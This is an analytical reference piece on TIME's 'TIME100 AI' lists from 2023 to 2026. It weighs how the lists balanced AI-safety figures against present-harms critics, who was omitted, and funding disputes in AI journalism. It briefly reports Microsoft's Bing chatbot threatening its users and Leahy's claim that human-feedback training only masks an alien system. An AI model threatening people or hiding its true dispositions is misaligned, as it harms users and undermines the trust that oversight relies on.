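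This is good evidence that people who have just read a story about extinction don't care less about bias or lost jobs. But many of the critics had institutions in mind. A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a newspaper has one front page, a foundation has a fixed budget and a legislature can pass only so many laws. The experiments also measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, while the public had been reading such headlines for more than a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the argument that influential plans for governing AI can hide documented harms. Settling the matter would require comparing grants, bills and news stories from before and after the spring of 2023.

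There is less evidence about newsrooms. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023. Only 13 percent were about positive uses of AI, and many warned of impending danger. But that danger could be anything from cheating in exams to extinction, so the figure doesn't show that coverage of one kind of risk crowded out coverage of another. Weiss-Blatt also quotes a Guardian writer whose article on worst cases had five times as many readers as the one on best cases. Editors therefore had a commercial reason to print frightening stories, but not necessarily to drop stories about bias.

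Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners have nevertheless continued to give such warnings. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) described an event in Berkeley where makers of videos about romance novels and climate change learned how to warn their audiences about rogue AI.

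Experts don't divide neatly into the two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three kinds of risk that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by centralised power (23.5 percent), disinformation (22.1 percent) and dangerous capabilities in AI systems (21.6 percent). Whittaker would share the worry about centralised power, and Hendrycks the one about weapons and cyberattacks.

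### Counting the camps

The following count is this reference's, not TIME's. It includes people known in September 2023 mainly for one cause. It leaves out people better known for running a company, holding office or building AI, whatever their views.

By this rule there were seven safety figures: Yudkowsky, Hendrycks, Whittlestone, Tegmark, Leike, Christiano and Russell. Including Hinton and Bengio makes nine. They made their names with neural networks, but by then the public knew them mainly for their warnings. The eleven present-harms critics were Gebru, Bender, Mitchell, Birhane, Raji, Whittaker, Narayanan and Kapoor, along with Kate Crawford, who studies the labour and resources that AI consumes; Joy Buolamwini, who campaigns against biased face recognition; and Rumman Chowdhury, who tests AI systems for bias.

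| Rule | Safety figures | Present-harms critics |
|---|---|---|
| Known chiefly for the cause | 7 | 11 |
| With Hinton and Bengio | 9 | 11 |
| With the borderline cases below | 15 | 16 |

The borderline cases on the safety side are Legg, Sutskever, the two Amodeis, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Ian Hogarth. Hogarth wrote an essay against the race to "God-like AI" before he led the British government's AI taskforce. The borderline cases on the other side are Alondra Nelson, Sarah Chander, Richard Mathenge, Nina Jankowicz and Kelly McKernan, who work on civil rights, content moderators' conditions, disinformation or artists' livelihoods. Tristan Harris, Sneha Revanur and Yi Zeng worry about both kinds of harm and could be counted on either side.

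The safety figures don't outnumber the critics under any of these rules. They might if people were counted by their beliefs, because that would add Altman, Hassabis and everyone else on the list who had signed the Statement on AI Risk. Those signatories also had far more power over AI than Bender or Birhane did.

Headcounts don't show how TIME presented people. TIME named ten of the people it profiled or interviewed in depth, including Whittaker, Hinton, Legg, Sutskever, a musician and a science fiction writer. The Bendheim Center for Finance's *Arvind Narayanan Named in TIME100 AI* (2023) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor appeared on the cover, as did Altman. Neither the list of profiles nor the cover suggests that TIME strongly favored one side.

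If anything, the tone of the entries favoured the critics. TIME called Bender a crucial foil to "a growing chorus of alarmists", which is not a neutral description of Hinton and Bengio. It was harder on Andreessen, whose optimism it called unsurprising given his investments. Perrigo, who wrote several of the entries, describes himself as agnostic on existential risk. TIME also put Gebru on its general list of influential people in 2022 and Mitchell in 2023, and gave LeCun an award in February 2024.

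### Criticism of TIME and of AI journalism

The published argument about framing was mostly about AI coverage in general, and very little of it was about this list. Much of the response to the list itself came from universities and funders congratulating their own people. The Daily Princetonian's *Prominent AI fairness advocates among Princeton AI luminaries* (2023) listed five Princetonians, including both critics of bias and the head of Anthropic.

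Weiss-Blatt criticized TIME's "End of Humanity" cover of June 2023. She argues that reporters repeat warnings of catastrophe without explaining that many come from two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism, or that a few very rich donors have paid for much of the work. She wants every such story to identify the people giving the warnings and their funders.

That is a reasonable request, but it should apply to everyone. The Heising-Simons Foundation funded both Buolamwini's and Gebru's organisations (Perkins, 2023, *Technology and Society Grantees Included in TIME Magazine’s 100 Most Influential People*), and Meta paid LeCun. Knowing this helps a reader judge their motives, but it doesn't show whether any of them was right.

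In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) also accuses a documentary about AI of false balance. She objects to putting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. One could make the same complaint about TIME's list, which included both, but it would be weaker because TIME was choosing people for their influence and did not have to vouch for their theories. Weiss-Blatt's own Freethink article gives a reason to include Yudkowsky. In it she quotes the head of his old forum, LessWrong, boasting that the forum's ideas had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

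A separate dispute is about who pays for AI journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute, which issued the pause letter, and Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2025 OpenAI complained to NBC News that a Tarbell fellow had written a critical story about the company, and NBC added a disclosure. Tani reports that TIME had taken four fellows over several years, and suggests that editors consider carefully before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

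Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the center never directs coverage and keeps its funding strictly separate from its fellows' work. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media said fellows answer to their newsroom's editors. Naina Bajekal, who led the selection of TIME's list and is now director of communications at Coefficient Giving, told Tani that Coefficient Giving has no involvement in coverage decisions. Her later job isn't evidence of how she chose names in 2023, and Tani doesn't connect any fellow with the list.

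## Who was left out, and what later editions changed

People who complained about omissions from the 2023 list mostly named engineers and scientists. The only safety figure they named was Bengio, who was in fact on the list. Later editions added several of the missing people and dropped most of the original hundred.

### The missing engineers

A day after the list was published, Matthew Mayo (2023) wrote in KDnuggets' *Time 100 AI* that people on Twitter were already discussing "significant exclusions", and that Jürgen Schmidhuber and Andrej Karpathy seemed to come up repeatedly. He didn't count the posts, so his article doesn't show how common the complaint was. Mayo would have added some names and removed others himself, but he treated the list as a snapshot of how a popular magazine reports on AI and declined to endorse it as authoritative.

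Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist who helped invent long short-term memory, a neural network design that can retain information over long sequences. Speech recognition and machine translation relied on it for years. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio also made their names with older work, as his supporters could fairly point out, but they were at the centre of the public argument about AI in 2023. Jacobs said he wanted a map of power and relationships, which is different from a list honouring past achievements.

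The case for Karpathy is stronger because his influence was current. He had led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot, and Analytics India Magazine praised his YouTube coding tutorials and NanoGPT, free code he released in January 2023 for training medium-sized language models. Programmers might well have learned from him how ChatGPT worked, but a magazine can easily overlook influence that isn't tied to a job title.

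Analytics India Magazine argued for including nine more people. Its strongest case was for Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who oversaw GPT-3, GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. TIME may have left her out because it already had five people from OpenAI, but that is a weak reason, since one of the five was the vice president of global affairs. Ten weeks after the list appeared, Murati briefly replaced Altman as chief executive.

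The magazine's other candidates included Jakub Pachocki, who led the research on GPT-4; David Silver, who led the project behind the Go program AlphaGo; and Daphne Koller, who applies machine learning to the search for new medicines. It also named Ashish Vaswani, an author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The magazine wrote that ChatGPT wouldn't exist without his contributions. That may be true, but the paper had eight authors, and it is hard to say which of them should be on the list. The magazine also didn't say who should be removed to keep the list at a hundred.

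The most surprising absences, which none of these complaints covered, were Sundar Pichai, Satya Nadella and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and Meta. TIME did list people who worked for them, such as Hassabis and LeCun, and may have preferred those closer to the research. But the three men decided how much money and computing power that research received, so a map of the power centres behind AI should have included them.

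Analytics Drift's *TIME Notably Omits Schmidhuber and Bengio from List* is wrong about Bengio, whom TIME included as a Thinker. The article described TIME's reasons for the supposed omission as unclear.

### Connor Leahy

None of the list's 97 entries is for Connor Leahy, though he is sometimes described as one of the safety figures on it. The mistake is understandable. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a group that set out to build an open version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2021 it released GPT-J, then the largest open model of that kind. He co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, in 2022 and led it as chief executive. He also signed the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk.

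TIME's reporters also knew him. Perrigo quoted him in a February 2023 article about Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening its users, and interviewed him in January 2024. TIME has not explained his absence or any other omission.

Leahy doubts that training a model on human feedback, the method Christiano helped to develop, solves the alignment problem. He told Perrigo that it puts "a nice little mask" on a system that remains alien underneath, and that an unexpected prompt can make the mask slip. He has accused the large AI companies of trying to evade government oversight, and has campaigned for governments to pause AGI development. According to the headline of his TIME interview, he also proposed a more modest first step, regulating deepfakes. The pause he wants is close to Yudkowsky's remedy, but unlike Yudkowsky, Leahy has run a group that gave away language models.

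In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent extinction by superintelligent AI, where he is now US director. He was not among the Leaders or Innovators in 2024, 2025 or 2026. His name is also missing from press accounts of the other two categories, but those accounts list only some of the people chosen.

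### The New York Times guide

In December 2023 The New York Times published a much shorter guide to the people behind the modern AI movement. Yudkowsky was one of the twelve people in it, according to the biography from his publisher, Hachette. The guide named no women, and critics complained about the omission.

TIME had counted 41 women and nonbinary people among its hundred. Twelve names drawn at random from that list would all be men only about once in a thousand tries, so the length of the Times guide doesn't explain why its twelve were all men. The guide's subject explains a little more. The Times was describing how the movement began, so it concentrated on founders and investors, while TIME also included critics, officials and artists. Yudkowsky fitted both approaches. He had no company or public office, but he had influenced people who later ran the leading laboratories.

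### The 2024 edition

TIME published its second list in September 2024. In his introduction (TIME, 2024), Jacobs wrote that 91 of its members had not been on the first, which he took as a sign of how quickly the field was changing. But the editors had interviewed their sources and consulted people from the 2023 list to find "the best new additions" to it, so they would have found new names even if the field had been changing slowly.

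Some of the additions look like corrections. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024) lists Pichai, Nadella and Zuckerberg as Leaders, Murati and Koller as Innovators, and Karpathy as a Thinker. There is no comparable sign that TIME changed its mind about Schmidhuber.

Jacobs explained the interest in large companies by writing that start-up laboratories had dominated AI in 2023, while a few technology giants had outsize influence in 2024 because the start-ups needed their money and computing power. But OpenAI already depended on Microsoft in 2023, so TIME noticed these executives' influence a year late.

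TIME also continued to list people concerned with the present harms of AI, including Kauna Malgwi, who chaired the Nigerian chapter of a content moderators' union, and Tania Rodríguez, an environmental activist. The youngest person listed was Francesca Mani, aged 15, who campaigns for protections for victims of deepfakes.

### The protest over Elon Musk

TIME listed Musk as a Leader in 2023, and his absence in 2024 drew louder complaints than any omission from the first list. The Express Tribune (2024), a Pakistani newspaper, reported widespread controversy on social media but quoted only three posts. One user thought everyone on the list would have put Musk on it, and another accused TIME of a personal vendetta.

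Musk's supporters had a good case for including him. Since the first list, his company xAI had released the chatbot Grok and built Colossus, one of the largest computers for training AI. Some of them were especially annoyed that Scarlett Johansson was on the cover, but TIME had better reasons for choosing her than they acknowledged. She had accused OpenAI of giving ChatGPT a voice like hers, and the dispute raised a question about consent among people who don't follow the technical side of AI. The Indian actor Anil Kapoor, whose inclusion also drew complaints, had won a court order against AI imitations of himself.

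The Express Tribune also noted that Salesforce's venture arm had invested in Anthropic, a competitor of xAI. TIME had disclosed this on the list, and there is no evidence that it affected Musk's place. The preference for new names only partly explains his absence. It left room for only about nine people from 2023, but TIME gave one of those places to Altman. The vendetta theory became harder to believe in August 2025, when Musk returned as a Leader in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025). He kept his place in 2026.

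### Safety figures in the four editions

The table below counts people known at the time mainly for trying to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, through research, policy or public warnings. It includes Hinton and Bengio but leaves out the heads of the large AI companies. It lists everyone who fits for 2023 but only the clearest cases for later years, so the later counts are minimums and can't show whether TIME lost interest in safety.

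| Edition | New to the list | Safety figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | Bengio, Christiano, Hendrycks, Hinton, Leike, Russell, Tegmark, Whittlestone, Yudkowsky |
| 2024 | 91 | At least six: Amanda Askell, Geoffrey Irving, Leike, Chris Olah, Sutskever, Helen Toner |
| 2025 | 84 | At least two: Bengio, Russell |
| 2026 | No more than 89 | At least one: Sutskever |

Sutskever was a borderline safety figure in 2023, but he counts as one from 2024 because he had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. Readers who consider that company just another competitor in the AI race would exclude him.

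These six people from the 2024 list had all worked at OpenAI or sat on its board. Toner was one of the directors who dismissed Altman. Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, and Askell, a philosopher who works on the character of the chatbot Claude, had both moved to Anthropic. Jacobs wrote in his introduction that several of OpenAI's top safety leaders had left since the first list, raising concern about the pace of development. This may explain why the editors chose people who could talk about the company from experience.

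Irving had left the industry altogether after eight years, including time at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), he says that alignment is solvable but progress is slow, so companies may build very powerful AI before they know how to control it. He had concluded that economic pressure made it hard for laboratories to put safety first even if they wanted to, and joined Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to work on coordination instead. Evaluators there and elsewhere had so far found only limited risks, and Irving was planning what the institute should do if they found serious ones. At the time, companies gave the institute access to their models voluntarily.

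In his introduction to the 2025 list, Jacobs noted that only 16 of the people on it had been on an earlier list (TIME, 2025). He mentioned Bengio and Pope Leo XIV among those warning about AI. The table's rule excludes the Pope because he is better known for other work. In its press release, TIME (2025) announced in-depth profiles of or interviews with four people, including Russell, who had by then co-founded an international association for safe and ethical AI.

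The 2026 edition includes three people whose work involves AI safety, though none is known only for it. Jack Clark of Anthropic returned as a Shaper, according to Viltovsky (2026), writing for the Russian site Lifehacker. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) includes Arvind Raman, the acting head of the US government centre that tests AI models. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) describes the third, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and thinks safety should advance at the same pace as capability. In March he set up a team to evaluate models from around the world and write a framework for managing their risks. All three have more direct control over how people test or build AI than most of the researchers on the first list had.

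### New names and lost influence

The changes from year to year are not a reliable record of who gained and lost influence. About nine people kept their places in 2024, including Altman, Huang, Hassabis, Leike and Sutskever. That left about four places for everyone else from the first list, which had eight other safety figures and eleven present-harms critics, so at least 15 of these 19 people were gone within a year. They can't all have become unimportant. Hinton, for example, won a Nobel Prize the month after the second list came out.

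Being listed again is more informative than being dropped, because TIME gave few places to people it had already chosen. Leike and Sutskever both returned to the list in the year they left OpenAI, when their reasons for leaving had become news. Murati was still at OpenAI when she joined the list in 2024, but was running her own company, Thinking Machines Lab, when she returned in TIME's *Mira Murati* (2026). LeCun also returned in 2026, after leaving Meta to found a start-up.

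Jensen Huang's absence from the 2026 list shows that a person can be dropped without having lost influence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026), he had been on every previous edition, and he was one of the eight "Architects of AI" whom TIME jointly named Person of the Year for 2025. Nvidia had just reported some of the largest quarterly earnings in American corporate history. The new list included Paris Hilton and Ben Affleck, but the only person from Nvidia was Josh Parker, its head of sustainability.

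TIME left out Huang, whom it had already written about three times, but it was still interested in the people who supply AI's hardware. The list includes the heads of the chip companies Broadcom, Micron and Cerebras, and of CoreWeave and Nscale, which rent out computing power. Their inclusion counts against Viltovsky's explanation. He takes the absence of Huang, Zuckerberg and the SoftBank founder Masayoshi Son as a sign that attention had moved from suppliers of computing power to people who build applications, rather than as a snub.
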